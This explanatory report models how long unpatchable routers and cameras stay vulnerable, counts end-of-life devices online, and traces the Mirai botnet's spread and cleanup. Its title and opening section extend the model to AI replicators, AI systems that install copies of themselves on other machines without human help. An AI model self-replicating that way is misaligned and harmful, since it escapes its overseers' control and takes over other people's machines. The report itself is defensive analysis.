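# Devices that are never patched: hardware retirement as the removal process for malware and AI replicators

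## How a device stops being infected, and how it stops being vulnerable

A never-patched device is a router, camera, TV box or other networked hardware that gets no security fix, because none exists, the hardware can't accept one, or nobody installs it. Any weakness in it stays open for as long as it is plugged in. Since 2016, criminals and state-backed groups have hijacked very large numbers of these devices and used them to knock websites offline and probe military and government networks. Owners and internet companies can remove the malware (hostile software) from a device, and a restart is often enough. But the weakness remains, so the same malware can infect the device again the next day.

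If nobody will ever patch a device, it stays vulnerable until its owner unplugs it for good, so how quickly people replace old routers determines how long malware has devices to infect. The same might be true of AI replicators, which are AI systems that install working copies of themselves on other machines without human help.

### Small computers with one job

An embedded device is a computer built into a product to do a particular job. Angrishi (2017), in *Turning Internet of Things(IoT) into Internet of Vulnerabilities (IoV)*, suggests thinking of a refrigerator as a computer that keeps things cold. Most embedded devices run a version of the Linux operating system. They have little working memory and little storage for firmware (the permanent software that runs the device), and they rarely have a screen or keyboard.

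"Internet of things", or IoT, is a loose name for these products when they have a network connection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) currently defines an IoT device as one with at least one network interface and at least one part that senses or acts on the physical world, such as a camera sensor or a door lock (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026, *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers*). Read strictly, this definition excludes the ordinary home router, which senses nothing. The distinction matters little for security, since the same malware often infects both routers and cameras.

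### Why the fix never arrives

On laptops and phones, a small number of security-conscious companies control the most sensitive software, and automatic updates are routine. Embedded devices come from a great many makers, and automatic updates are not routine. An older NIST guide for organizations that run IoT devices lists the ways updating can fail. The maker may never release a patch, or may stop releasing patches while people are still using the product, sometimes because the supplier of a component has stopped fixing it. Some devices have no means of changing their software. In a few cases, such as equipment that controls machinery, operators may reasonably decide that an untested update is more dangerous than the flaw.

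Much of this happens because makers and buyers disagree about how long a product should last. A maker may design a camera for a few years of use, while the buyer expects to keep it until it breaks. Fagan and colleagues note that customers frequently expect IoT products to last for decades. The maker stops issuing security updates at some point between these two lifespans, on a date called the end of support (also "end of life").

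Researchers keep finding flaws in devices after their end-of-life date. In *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) collected 294 known vulnerabilities in discontinued models from D-Link, which makes routers and cameras. Of these, 182 (62 percent) became known after the model's end-of-life date. D-Link's DSL-2640B modem-router reached that date in May 2013. In 2020 researchers found five new vulnerabilities in it, and D-Link said it would not fix them. Thousands of units were still online, and attackers had already used malware to redirect the web traffic of some of them.

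Makers sometimes patch a discontinued product, so the cutoff is a little less strict than its name suggests. Wang and colleagues found these late patches "ad hoc and incomplete": they covered only a few of the affected models, and attackers could bypass some of them.

Even when a good patch exists, somebody has to install it, and the owner may not know there is a problem. Angrishi points out that most IoT malware has little or no effect on how the device performs, so an infected camera or router keeps working. Owners are also hard to warn. Antonakakis, April and colleagues observe in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that IoT devices carry no public sign of who owns them and that no established channel exists for reaching the owners.

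### Worms and botnets

A worm is malware that spreads from machine to machine without anyone clicking on anything. Each infected machine searches for others with the same weakness. A botnet is a set of infected devices that one operator commands, usually by sending instructions from a machine called a command server. Some botnets spread as worms do, some grow because the operator's own servers infect new devices, and many combine the two methods. Antonakakis and colleagues call Mirai "worm-like" because its infected devices searched for new targets while a separate program installed the malware.

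The classic use of a botnet is the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which thousands of devices send requests to a website at the same moment until real visitors can't get through. Another is the residential proxy, a service that sends customers' traffic through household connections, with or without the owners' consent. Neither use requires much from any single device, so even a slow old router is useful to botnet operators.

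### Three ways out

A device can stop being infected in three ways, which have quite different effects on how many devices malware could infect.

*Clearance* removes the malware from a device that stays in use and stays vulnerable. Much IoT malware, including Mirai, sits only in temporary memory, so a restart clears it. Threat researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the network company Lumen Technologies, found that most of the malware in a botnet they named Raptor Train could not survive a restart. They judged the botnet to be the work of a Chinese state group, and inferred that its operators did not mind losing devices because the internet had so many vulnerable ones that they could easily replace them.

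*Patching* closes the weakness with an update. When a Mirai variant hit Deutsche Telekom's home routers in November 2016, the company patched them through its automatic update system, and the infections subsided. The decline was not immediate, and Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the routers may have needed a restart before the patch took effect.

*Retirement* is the permanent disconnection or replacement of a device. It ends both the infection and the vulnerability, regardless of the malware or the maker's policy. Antonakakis and colleagues conclude their recommendations on unsupported devices by warning that the risk those devices pose to the internet will only grow "unless taken offline".

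So it helps to keep two counts apart. One is the number of infected devices. The other is the vulnerable pool, meaning all devices in use that a given malware could infect, infected or not. Clearance lowers the first count and leaves the second alone. Only patching and retirement lower the second. (A filter that an internet provider puts in front of its customers' devices falls awkwardly between the categories. It does the work of a patch while it stays in place, and the weakness is back the day someone removes it.)

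Headlines about botnets nearly always give the number of infected devices rather than the number of vulnerable ones. If a botnet falls from 300,000 devices to 30,000, owners may have scrapped nine-tenths of the devices, or the operator may have stopped reinfecting devices that are all still online and open to infection by someone else.

### A model of a pool that nobody patches

The standard epidemiological model for diseases that people recover from without becoming immune, such as gonorrhea, is called SIS (susceptible–infected–susceptible). A device that is cleared by a restart and then reinfected follows the same cycle. Retiring a device corresponds to a death in the model, and replacing it corresponds to a birth.

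Suppose N devices are in use, and N stays constant because every retired device gets a replacement. The other quantities are:

- S, the number of devices that are vulnerable and currently uninfected
- I, the number that are infected
- μ, the retirement rate, or the share of devices that owners retire per year (if devices last five years on average, μ is one-fifth, or 0.2)
- v, the share of replacement devices that are vulnerable
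- β, the infection rate, or how many devices per year one infected device would infect if every device it reached were vulnerable and uninfected
- γ, the clearance rate, or the share of infected devices that lose the malware per year while staying in use

Two equations then describe how the numbers change over time:

dI/dt = βSI/N − (γ + μ)I

dS/dt = vμN − βSI/N + γI − μS

In the first equation, new infections occur at rate βSI/N, because each of the I infected devices makes β attempts a year and a fraction S/N of those reach a device that can be infected. Infections end through clearance or retirement, so the removal rate is γ + μ. In the second equation, newly bought vulnerable devices add vμN a year, infection takes devices out of S, clearance returns them, and retirement removes some permanently.

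Adding the two equations gives the size of the vulnerable pool, S + I:

d(S + I)/dt = vμN − μ(S + I)

β and γ cancel, so the size of the pool depends only on which devices people buy and when they throw them away, not on how fast the malware spreads or how often people clear it. Left alone, the pool settles at vN. If patching existed, it would add a second loss term alongside retirement.

Next comes the question of whether malware can survive in such a pool. Put one infected device into a pool of size vN where nearly everything else is uninfected. A fraction v of its attempts succeed, so it causes βv infections a year, and it stays infected for 1/(γ + μ) years on average. Multiplying the two gives the reproduction number, the count of further infections that one infected device causes before its removal:

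R0 = βv/(γ + μ)

If R0 is above 1, each infection more than replaces itself and the malware spreads. It does not spread forever, because infected devices increasingly run into others that already have the malware. Growth stops when new infections exactly balance removals. Setting dI/dt to zero gives S/N = (γ + μ)/β, which is the same as v/R0. The rest of the vulnerable share is infected:

I/N = v(1 − 1/R0)

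With R0 at 2, half of the vulnerable pool is infected at any moment; with R0 at 10, nine-tenths of it is.

When every device is vulnerable (v = 1), this is the SIS model with births and deaths that Hethcote (1989) solves exactly in *Three Basic Epidemiological Models*. Hethcote proves that above the threshold the infected share approaches 1 − 1/R0 from any nonzero starting share, and that at or below the threshold the infection dies out. Without births and deaths, the model reduces to the simpler version in the Institute for Disease Modeling's documentation, where the steady infected share is 1 − γ/β. If nobody ever clears or retires a device, there is no threshold, and every vulnerable device ends up infected.

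Reducing the vulnerable share v works much as vaccination does in Hethcote's account of herd immunity. If an infected person would infect five others in a wholly susceptible population, at least 80 percent of people must be immune to stop the disease. For devices, the equivalent is a vulnerable share below one in five. But immunity here comes only with a new purchase, so even if a law made all new products safe tomorrow, the old ones would stay vulnerable until they were retired.

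### What a five-year lifetime implies

If devices last five years on average (μ = 0.2), all are vulnerable, and infections are never cleared before retirement, then R0 is β divided by 0.2, which exceeds 1 when β exceeds 0.2 per year. The malware would persist indefinitely if an infected device caused slightly more than one new infection in five years. At two new infections in five years, half of all devices would eventually be infected. Infections would grow slowly, doubling every three and a half years at first, but nothing in the model would stop the spread.

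If makers stop selling vulnerable devices altogether, v drops to zero and the pool shrinks by the same proportion every year, following e^(−μt). Half of it remains after 3.5 years, a tenth after 11.5, and a hundredth after 23.

This long tail comes from assuming that a new device is as likely to be retired in any given year as an old one, which makes lifetimes vary widely around their average. Hethcote states this assumption for people, and it carries over to devices. At the opposite extreme, every device is retired when it is exactly five years old. If sales had been steady beforehand, the devices in use would have ages spread evenly from zero to five years, and once vulnerable sales stopped, the number of vulnerable devices would fall in a straight line to zero over five years.

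| Years since the last vulnerable sale | Pool left, constant yearly chance of retirement | Pool left, all retire at exactly five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 80% |
| 2.5 | 61% | 50% |
| 5 | 37% | 0% |
| 10 | 14% | 0% |
| 15 | 5% | 0% |

The average lifetime is the same in both columns. The two pools barely differ in the first year, but by year five one is empty and the other still holds more than a third of its devices. The average lifetime alone is therefore little help in estimating when malware runs out of hosts, which depends on the devices that people keep unusually long.

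Clearance ends infections sooner but doesn't shrink the pool of vulnerable devices any faster. Black Lotus Labs found that a device stayed in the Raptor Train botnet for about 17 days on average. That figure covers every cause of removal, but if devices last five years, retirement would account for only about 1 percent of removals, so treating them all as clearance introduces little error. A 17-day stay makes γ about 21.5 per year, which raises the total removal rate from 0.2 to 21.7 per year. The threshold for spread therefore rises about a hundredfold, from one new infection per infected device every five years to one every 17 days.

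Raptor Train's operators kept their botnet going despite this hundredfold difference, which would have wiped out a slow-spreading worm. Black Lotus Labs put the botnet's average size in August 2024 at about 30,000 devices. In a steady state, the number of infected devices equals the number of new infections per day times the average length of an infection. With an average infection of about 17 days, the botnet would have needed roughly 1,800 new infections a day to stay that size, or over 600,000 a year. Black Lotus Labs counted only a little more than 200,000 distinct devices over the period since mid-2023, probably because the operators were hijacking many of the same devices repeatedly, as the SIS loop would suggest, and because the averages hide a lot of variation.

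Clearance combined with retirement does still help in the long run. Suppose that when sales of vulnerable devices stop, malware has a β of 100, meaning each infected device would cause about two infections a week in a wholly vulnerable population. Without clearance, R0 starts at 500, and the malware can sustain itself until the vulnerable pool shrinks to one five-hundredth of its size, which takes 31 years. With clearance every 17 days, R0 starts at 4.6 and the wait is under eight years. But more than a fifth of the vulnerable devices are still in use at that point, and different malware that spreads five or ten times faster could spread among them immediately.

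### How far to trust the model

Some evidence supports treating botnets this way. *Integrated Cyber-Physical Resiliency for Power Grids under IoT-Enabled Dynamic Botnet Attacks* (2024) uses an SIS model to estimate how many internet-connected energy devices an attacker could hold, and cites earlier work as showing that the model tracks botnet spread with high accuracy. This evidence covers only spread, so it doesn't show whether the model accurately describes retirement over many years.

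The even-mixing assumption, that any infected device is equally likely to reach any other, is clearly false in detail. Internet providers hand out the same router model to whole regions, so vulnerable devices cluster, and some sit behind filters that block all outside traffic. The power-grid paper replaces even mixing with a network in which a few devices have far more links than the rest.

A bigger problem is that R0, though useful for worms, means very little for botnets in which the infected devices don't spread the malware. In Raptor Train, the operators delivered the malware from dedicated servers they had rented. New infections in such a botnet depend on the operators' effort and hardly at all on how many devices they already hold, so the threshold no longer applies. Even if someone cleared every infected device at once, the operators could start again from nothing the next day, as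 long as vulnerable devices remained.

Constant rates are also a simplification. Some people restart their router every week and others never do, so a 17-day average may include devices that stay infected for a year. How long owners keep a device also varies, which leaves more vulnerable devices in use many years later. Suppose half of buyers keep a device for two years on average and the other half for eight, for the same overall mean of five. At any moment the slow replacers own four-fifths of the devices in use, because they keep each one longer. If sales of vulnerable devices then stop, 19 percent of the pool is still in use 11.5 years later, nearly double the share if all buyers averaged five years.

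Most of these problems affect the pool equation less than the rest of the model. The equation doesn't depend on mixing, and it holds whether worms or servers do the infecting, as long as infected devices retire at about the same rate as healthy ones, which is plausible if owners rarely notice an infection. But its results depend heavily on the mean device lifetime, and five years was only an assumption. If the true mean is ten years, the pool would take twice as long to shrink as calculated above.

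## How many unsupported devices are online, and how long they stay in use

To quantify the vulnerable pool, we need to know how many unsupported devices are online and how quickly owners retire them. Researchers have counted the devices reasonably well, at least those visible from the open internet. They have much less data on retirement, and most published figures for how long people keep a router or camera are estimates.

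### The 2021 count

Wang and colleagues collected the names of 894 models that D-Link, TP-Link and Netgear list as no longer supported. They searched for these models using ZoomEye, a search engine that probes addresses across the internet and records what kind of device answers. Once a week from June 2020 to May 2021, they ran the search, sent test messages to the addresses it returned, and counted a device as active if it replied.

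The last search found 2,166,088 active devices, belonging to 159 of the 894 models. About 1.1 million were routers and just under a million were cameras. Nearly 300,000 belonged to models that had lost support more than five years earlier. One model, the D-Link DSL-2640B, accounted for 125,907 of those.

For D-Link models only, the team also looked up known vulnerabilities and confirmed them by running the firmware in an emulator, reading its code, or testing a device they had bought. They found at least one vulnerability in 125 of 433 models (29 percent). These included popular models, so they made up 92 percent of active D-Link devices, or about 1.17 million. Around 519,000 devices had a high-risk flaw. These totals are probably a little too high because they don't account for owners who may have installed one of D-Link's occasional late patches.

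The count of active devices may also be too high. Before choosing ZoomEye, the team tested it on ten models and could confirm 24 to 70 percent of the devices it listed, depending on the model. The average, weighted by number of devices, was about 44 percent. If that rate applied to the full count, the confirmed total would be under a million. The true figure is probably higher, because the weekly test messages should have removed many dead addresses.

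A much bigger error is that the count of two million clearly leaves out most of the unsupported hardware in use. The search covered only three of the many manufacturers, used US product lists for two of them, and could find only devices that respond to connections from the open internet. Most household devices sit behind a router and don't. Bitdefender (2026), a security company, found that homes now average 24 connected devices. Its data came from about 10.4 million home routers, so that sample alone would include roughly 250 million devices, counting phones and laptops. Malware on the open internet usually can't reach devices behind a router directly either, so each one matters less than an exposed device.

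The most important result for retirement is that the number of active devices did not fall. The list of models stayed fixed for the last six months of the study. If devices lasted five years on average and no new ones came online, their number should have dropped by almost 10 percent in that time. Wang and colleagues suggest that people were still buying these products, since 40 of D-Link's unsupported models were on sale on Amazon. Stale ZoomEye records could also hide a decline. In 2020 the team bought one of the unsupported routers, a DIR-818LW, three years after its support ended. It came with firmware from January 2014, and the two most recent updates would not install.

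Vulnerable devices keep entering the pool after a maker's end-of-support date, so the model's v stays above zero until shops run out of stock.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

*Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street* (Tay, Nath and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent count of vulnerable, unsupported devices online. The team ran firmware from 566 router and camera models by eight makers in an emulator and tried 54 publicly known attacks on it. At least one attack worked on 312 of the models. Over four weeks in April and May 2025, the team used the device search engine ZoomEye to estimate how many devices of each model were online. They estimated that 1.88 million vulnerable devices were past end of support, compared with about 60,800 that makers still supported.

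This figure isn't comparable with the 2.17 million from 2021, so the difference doesn't show that the number of unsupported devices online is falling. Tay and colleagues covered different makers and models, and counted only models that their attacks had worked on, whereas the 2021 figure included every active unsupported device. The closest 2021 equivalent is the 1.17 million vulnerable D-Link devices, a count that covers only one maker.

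The newer count also has errors. When the team rechecked 60 of its undisclosed findings by hand, 13 were not the flaw it was testing for, although nine of those 13 were real crashes with another cause. The team also believes its device numbers are a large underestimate, because most home devices cannot be seen from outside the home network.

Shadowserver, a nonprofit that scans the internet for security problems, reported a far smaller number in 2026, with over 57,500 addresses tagged as end-of-life. But that count covers only exposed web services, and the tag applies to outdated software as well as devices.

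Both academic studies deal mainly with routers and cameras. This is less of a limitation than it might seem, because attackers target these two types most, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*. The blocked traffic still included attempts to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys equipment. This is weak evidence that many of the old Linksys devices are still running, because trying an old attack takes almost no effort.

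### How long owners keep a device

People may keep household electronics for five to ten years, but makers may issue security updates for only two to four of those, according to Bitdefender figures in Pogorelec (2026), *Smart TVs can harbor unpatched security flaws and track what you watch*. Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers*, an article about the study by Tay and colleagues, gives a service life of six, eight or ten years for network hardware such as routers. Neither article cites a survey, but both ranges suggest that the five-year average used earlier for the model was somewhat short.

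The difference between service life and support period is the time a device spends in use without updates. By Bitdefender's figures, this could be one to eight years. The table below shows the resulting share of devices in use that are past support, assuming steady sales and support that starts on the day of purchase. The third column assumes that every device retires at the same age, and the fourth assumes that owners retire a constant share of devices each year.

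| Average time in use | Support period | Past support, same retirement age | Past support, constant yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 years | 20% | 45% |
| 7.5 years | 3 years | 60% | 67% |
| 10 years | 2 years | 80% | 82% |

Under the middle assumptions, about two-thirds of the devices in people's homes no longer get updates. Five years of support, which Trovato (2026) gives as the minimum under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, would cut the shares in the middle row to 33 and 51 percent. All these figures are probably too low, because the support period usually starts when a model goes on sale. Someone who buys it two years later gets two years less support, and someone who bought a DIR-818LW in 2020 got none.

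The 2021 study allows a rough check on these estimates. Of the active devices with a known end-of-support date, roughly 23 percent had passed it more than five years earlier. If equal numbers of devices lose support each year and owners retire a constant share of them annually, a device stays in use for about 3.4 years on average after its support ends. With two to four years of supported use before that, the total is about 5.5 to 7.5 years, which is within Bitdefender's range. The real figure may well be higher, because the most common unsupported camera in the study, with about 180,000 active devices, had lost support only two years before. Such a large recent group lowers the share of devices more than five years past support, which lowers the estimate.

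There is also some direct evidence of very old devices. *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes a Japanese service that lets people test their home network for insecure devices. Among the devices that the service could identify were 42 models past end of support:

- 23 QNAP network storage drives, from 2009 to 2015
- 14 NEC routers, from 2010 to 2016
- 5 Panasonic cameras, from 2007 to 2012

These examples show that some people keep a camera or router for around a decade, but not how many do. *Modern smartphones are colliding with obsolete routers, creating issues* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that one in three users are on Wi-Fi routers with almost 20-year-old technology. That figure doesn't measure how many people keep a router for around a decade either, because a router can be much younger than the Wi-Fi standard it uses.

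There seem to be no comparable service-life figures for video recorders, TV boxes or industrial equipment. Industrial machinery probably lasts longer than any household device, but how much longer is a guess.

### Old code in new products

Many devices are already vulnerable when people buy them, because makers build firmware from libraries (software components written by others) and often leave old versions in place. The calculation so far leaves out this early vulnerability because it treats a device as safe until its support ends.

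*AutoFirm* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) measured how common known vulnerabilities are in the software libraries inside device firmware. Its tool downloads firmware from makers' websites, unpacks it, reads the name and version of each library, and looks up that version in the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. In 6,901 firmware files from 37 makers, it found 2,729 distinct vulnerabilities in 349 libraries. In 67.3 percent of cases, the maker had not updated an outdated library. Where makers did update, they took about 1.34 years on average.

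These numbers are somewhat too high as a measure of the danger, because a maker can repair a flaw without changing the version number, and some of the flawed code is in functions the device never uses. Tay and colleagues avoided this problem by running actual attacks, and found the same pattern. Of 41 attacks that worked on at least one unsupported model, 13 also worked on a model that was still supported. In one case, an Asus router that was still receiving updates had a flaw that researchers had publicly reported only for a discontinued Asus model with nearly identical code.

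Some of these flaws are many years old. *Decade-Old Pixie Dust Exploit Risk Persists in Modern Wireless Firmware, Report Says* (Apostol, 2025) describes a roughly ten-year-old weakness in Wi-Fi setup that the security company NetRise found in 24 devices from six makers, including in firmware released as late as July 2025. An attacker has to be within Wi-Fi range to use it, so it is little help to a botnet, but it shows how long makers can go on shipping a well-known flaw.

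### Devices that can't be patched, and devices that merely aren't

Hardware retirement would be a secondary concern if updates could fix most vulnerable devices. In October 2026, *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic* (Geller, 2026) covered a new report which found that known vulnerabilities with available patches were by far the biggest risk to connected devices. A year earlier, Bitdefender found that 99.4 percent of attacks on IoT flaws targeted known flaws that already had a fix, according to BetaNews' *Connected home devices face a surge in cyberattacks*.

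The 99.4 percent is a share of attacks, though, and we can learn very little about devices from it, because attackers keep trying the same old flaws whether or not the device they target has them. The sample is also skewed. Bitdefender's *The 2025 IoT Security Landscape Report* (2025) drew on 6.1 million homes with the company's security technology, and people in those homes are presumably less likely than most to own an abandoned router.

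A flaw can have a fix that most of the affected devices will never get. Wang and colleagues looked at six vulnerabilities that D-Link had patched after end of support. They found 97 combinations of a flaw and an affected model, and D-Link had issued a working patch for only 28. Owners had no working patch for the other 69, yet a tally of attacks would count all six flaws as known and fixed.

*Exploring the Network Edge* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, covers 181 vulnerabilities in routers, firewalls and similar equipment that the company added to its list of exploited flaws in 2025. Of these, 53 percent were in supported products and 42.5 percent were in products that were end-of-life or probably so. Botnets used 35 of the flaws, of which 21 were in end-of-life or probably end-of-life products and only 10 in supported ones. (VulnCheck's text gives the first share as 65 percent,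 but 21 of 35 is 60 percent.) VulnCheck also points out that the US government's list of exploited flaws normally includes only flaws that have a fix, so anyone relying on it will undercount unpatchable devices.

Only Tay and colleagues come close to measuring what share of vulnerable devices have no fix available. They estimate that 1.71 million devices online belonged to models with a flaw that the maker had never disclosed. Of these, 1.04 million (61 percent) belonged to models where the attack still worked on the latest firmware, so no update would have helped. Some of the rest had a fix in the latest firmware, and for others the team couldn't test the latest version. Undisclosed flaws are less likely to have a fix than disclosed ones, so 61 percent could be too high for all vulnerable devices. But the team found only about 250,000 devices with disclosed flaws. Even if all of those had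 a patch available, unpatchable devices would still make up just over half of the combined total.

Roughly half or more of the vulnerable routers and cameras visible from the internet can't be patched, and the October 2026 finding doesn't contradict that. Nobody seems to have measured this share for the far larger number of devices behind home routers.

The split also shifts over time, because people keep finding new flaws in old products, as they did in D-Link's. Tay and colleagues found 467 combinations of a model and a working attack, 328 of which came to light after support for the model had ended. Discoveries slowed only about three or four years after support ended. An owner who has installed every available update can therefore still end up with an unpatchable device.

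Longer support wouldn't solve all of this, because makers don't always fix flaws in the models they support. Around 850,000 of the devices in the study had a flaw that became public while the maker still supported the model, and the maker neither disclosed nor fixed it.

### What makes people replace a device

People keep old routers mainly because they still work. Tay told Arizona State University that owners may not know support has ended, since the device shows no warning. The university's article suggests replacing hardware every four to five years, but says people keep it for six to ten.

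Telling owners that their device is no longer supported seems to help. *Am I Infected?* reports a high remediation rate among users who learned that they had an end-of-support device, and a low one among users whose problem was Telnet, an insecure remote-login service. Perhaps people find "this product is too old" easier to act on than a warning about an unfamiliar setting. But these users had chosen to test their own networks, so a letter to a random household would probably do less.

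When someone sells an old router second-hand, it stays in use in another home, so the number of vulnerable devices does not fall. Tay and colleagues considered measuring this trade but decided that it would be a significant project in itself.

If a memory chip shortage or something else raises router prices, some owners will presumably put off buying a new one, but there are no good figures for how many. Routers that belong to an internet provider ought to be easier to retire, because the provider knows where they are and can decide to replace them all. Figures for how quickly providers do so are also hard to find.

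## Mirai and its descendants, 2016 to 2026

Mirai is malware that began infecting cameras, video recorders and routers in August 2016. Researchers recorded its spread from the first minute, another team ran an experiment on removing it from devices in people's homes, and criminals and state-backed groups have reused its code for a decade. This history makes Mirai a good case for comparing hardware retirement with the other ways an infection ends.

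### Factory passwords and temporary memory

Many embedded devices ship with the same username and password on every unit, and many owners never change them. Devices infected with Mirai contacted internet addresses at random and tried logins from a built-in list of 62 such pairs. When one worked, the operator's server installed the malware on the new device. The original Mirai did not need a software flaw to spread. An earlier botnet, BASHLITE, had worked in much the same way with a shorter list.

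Once installed, Mirai deleted its own file to make itself harder to find, so a restart cleared it. The operators lost little when this happened, because the factory password still worked after the restart and they could infect the device again.

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly devices are reinfected after a restart. They infected seven devices in a lab, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. The restart stopped the malware on all seven. On average, a new infection reached the router in under two minutes, a satellite TV receiver in under six, and the slowest of three storage drives in 47. Only the camera stayed clean for the full 48 hours of the test, apparently because it refused all logins for half an hour after a wrong password.

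### From one address to 600,000 devices

Antonakakis and colleagues tracked Mirai for seven months, mainly with a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million unused internet addresses. Traffic arriving there is mostly stray messages or malware looking for victims, and Mirai's messages had a quirk that made them easy to identify. They came from a total of 55.4 million addresses. This total is a poor measure of the botnet's size because internet providers keep giving home devices new addresses, so the team counted the devices that were active at the start of each hour. The team also obtained 1,028 samples of the program from decoy devices and a public malware collection, and used records of domain-name lookups to help tell one operator's botnet from another's.

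Mirai began spreading from a single IP address on August 1, 2016. Within a minute, 834 devices were scanning for new victims. Mirai had infected about 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The number of infections at first doubled about every 75 minutes, more slowly than for the earlier worms Code Red (37 minutes) and Blaster (nine minutes). "Understanding the Mirai Botnet" suggests that the devices' weak hardware, the low success rate of password guessing or the operator's server for installing the malware may have slowed its growth.

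In September 2016 the Mirai botnet settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. It peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November, after a variant began using a flaw in the remote-management system of home routers. By late February 2017 it had shrunk to about 100,000.

The mix of devices is less certain. The team could identify the device behind only 31.5 percent of the responses from infected addresses, and the results depended on which service had responded. Routers made up about half of the responses from file-transfer services, while cameras and video recorders made up 37 percent of those from secure web pages. Routers were a large part of the botnet, although early press reports had described it as one of cameras and recorders, probably because the malware had changed since those reports. A few makers accounted for most of the identified devices, with Dahua, Huawei and ZTE among the largest.

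Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5 percent of Mirai infections, and ten networks had 44 percent. Most infected devices searched for new victims at under 250 bytes per second, thousands of times slower than some earlier worms. Together they still sent the blog Krebs on Security 623 gigabits of traffic per second, the largest attack in the blog's history. A month later, an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted Amazon, Netflix and Twitter.

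### Why the botnet shrank

The router flaw had brought in European networks such as Eircom and TalkTalk, but they had dropped back down the rankings by December 10. Antonakakis and colleagues attribute the end of the November peak to prompt patching, including Deutsche Telekom's.

The longer decline, from 300,000 devices to 100,000, is harder to explain. Between September 21 and February 28, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5 percent on Telefónica Colombia's network, 90 percent on VNPT's in Vietnam and 80 percent on Claro's. These three networks account for 30 percent of the overall decrease. Based on this pattern, the study suggests that some providers acted against Mirai, but it doesn't establish what they did. They could have blocked the traffic, changed passwords remotely or installed new firmware.

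Retirement can't have done much of it. If devices last five years on average, owners would have retired about 8 percent of them in those 160 days, and some of the replacements would have been vulnerable too. A small loss of devices can wipe out malware that is barely spreading, but Mirai was spreading far too fast for that at the start, when each infected device was causing about 13 new infections a day. A provider could in principle have replaced 38,000 routers in five months, but blocking the traffic would have been far cheaper.

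Restarts alone don't explain the decline either, because owners were presumably also restarting devices in September, when the botnet held steady. Restarts could have shrunk it only if owners began restarting more often or reinfection slowed. Reinfection may well have slowed where operators lost interest, since Mirai relied on their servers to install it. Lookups for the original botnet's servers dominated in late September and early October, then gave way to lookups for newer groups' servers.

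Rival malware is the hardest factor to assess. Mirai shut down competing malware on the devices it took over, including other versions of Mirai. When one version replaced another, the device normally kept sending messages with the same quirk and stayed in the count. But if unrelated malware took over, the device would have dropped out of the count while still infected. The study doesn't estimate how often this happened, so some of the apparent decline may only reflect devices switching from Mirai to other malware.

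Patching ended the November spike, and action by providers probably explains a good part of the later fall. Nobody can tell from the published data how much each of the other causes contributed.

Antonakakis and colleagues expected the problem to outlast Mirai. They warned that hundreds of thousands of devices could lose support while still in use, leaving a protected class and an unprotected class, as had happened with Windows XP computers. They recommended automatic updates, with a way to undo a failed one and a fallback in case an attack disabled the update system. They also proposed that devices announce their model and firmware version to the local network, so that a home router could one day cut off remote access to vulnerable ones. For a device that will never get a fix, this would amount to partial retirement, since a camera, for example, would still work at home but couldn't be reached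 from the internet.

### What publishing the code changed

On September 30, 2016, someone posted Mirai's source code on a hacking forum. After that, people could build a botnet without writing the malware. By the end of February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues had found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests several independent operators. They also found 48 new password lists. Some operators seem to have been fighting each other, since about a tenth of the command servers' addresses were targets of Mirai attacks.

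Most changes to the malware made little difference. The group with the most lookups showed no sign of having made any, while another group kept adding passwords and ranked 19th out of 33. Exploiting the router flaw in November did matter, because it gave Mirai access to many devices that its passwords hadn't opened.

A new flaw can add a whole batch of devices already in people's homes to the vulnerable pool in a day, whereas the model adds devices only when people buy them. The pool for any one flaw or password list still shrinks as owners retire the hardware, but the malware family can last much longer because its authors keep adding exploits for other flaws. Even if people had scrapped every camera vulnerable to the 2016 password list, Mirai's descendants would have had other devices to infect.

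Mirai's targets changed quickly. By 2018, according to Çetin and colleagues, it spread mainly through factory passwords on devices' web pages, and less often through the older remote-login service that the original had used.

### Cleaning infected homes

Çetin and colleagues also ran an experiment on household infections, and its result is the best evidence that infections can end without the device being retired. They worked with a European internet provider that had several million customers. When the provider learned that a customer had a Mirai infection, it could quarantine the connection, so that only 41 approved websites would load and a page explained the problem. Customers could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form that said what they had done about the infection.

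From November 2017 to April 2018 the team randomly assigned infected customers to quarantine, an email or no notice for 14 days. It compared them with 97 customers the provider had quarantined earlier that year with a more technical message, and with two other groups that never received notices.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice (experiment) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
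| Email only (experiment) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine, clearer message (experiment) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Quarantine, earlier message | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Provider's cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine worked, and email had no detectable effect. More surprisingly, nearly three-quarters of the customers who received no notice (first row) were free of Mirai within two weeks. The group was small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 85 percent. Retirement can't explain even the low end of that range, because with a five-year average device lifetime it would have removed less than 1 percent of devices in two weeks.

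These devices were clean but still vulnerable, so Mirai would probably soon infect them again. In the lab test, Mirai reinfected six of the seven devices within an hour.

Yet most customers' devices were not reinfected. The team monitored all the customers for another 21 days and counted any who reappeared as never having been clean, so the 74 percent excludes quick reinfections. It followed the 97 customers from the earlier quarantine for five more months, and only five reappeared. A vulnerable device connected directly to the internet should not have stayed clean that long, so something beyond a restart must have changed in most of these homes.

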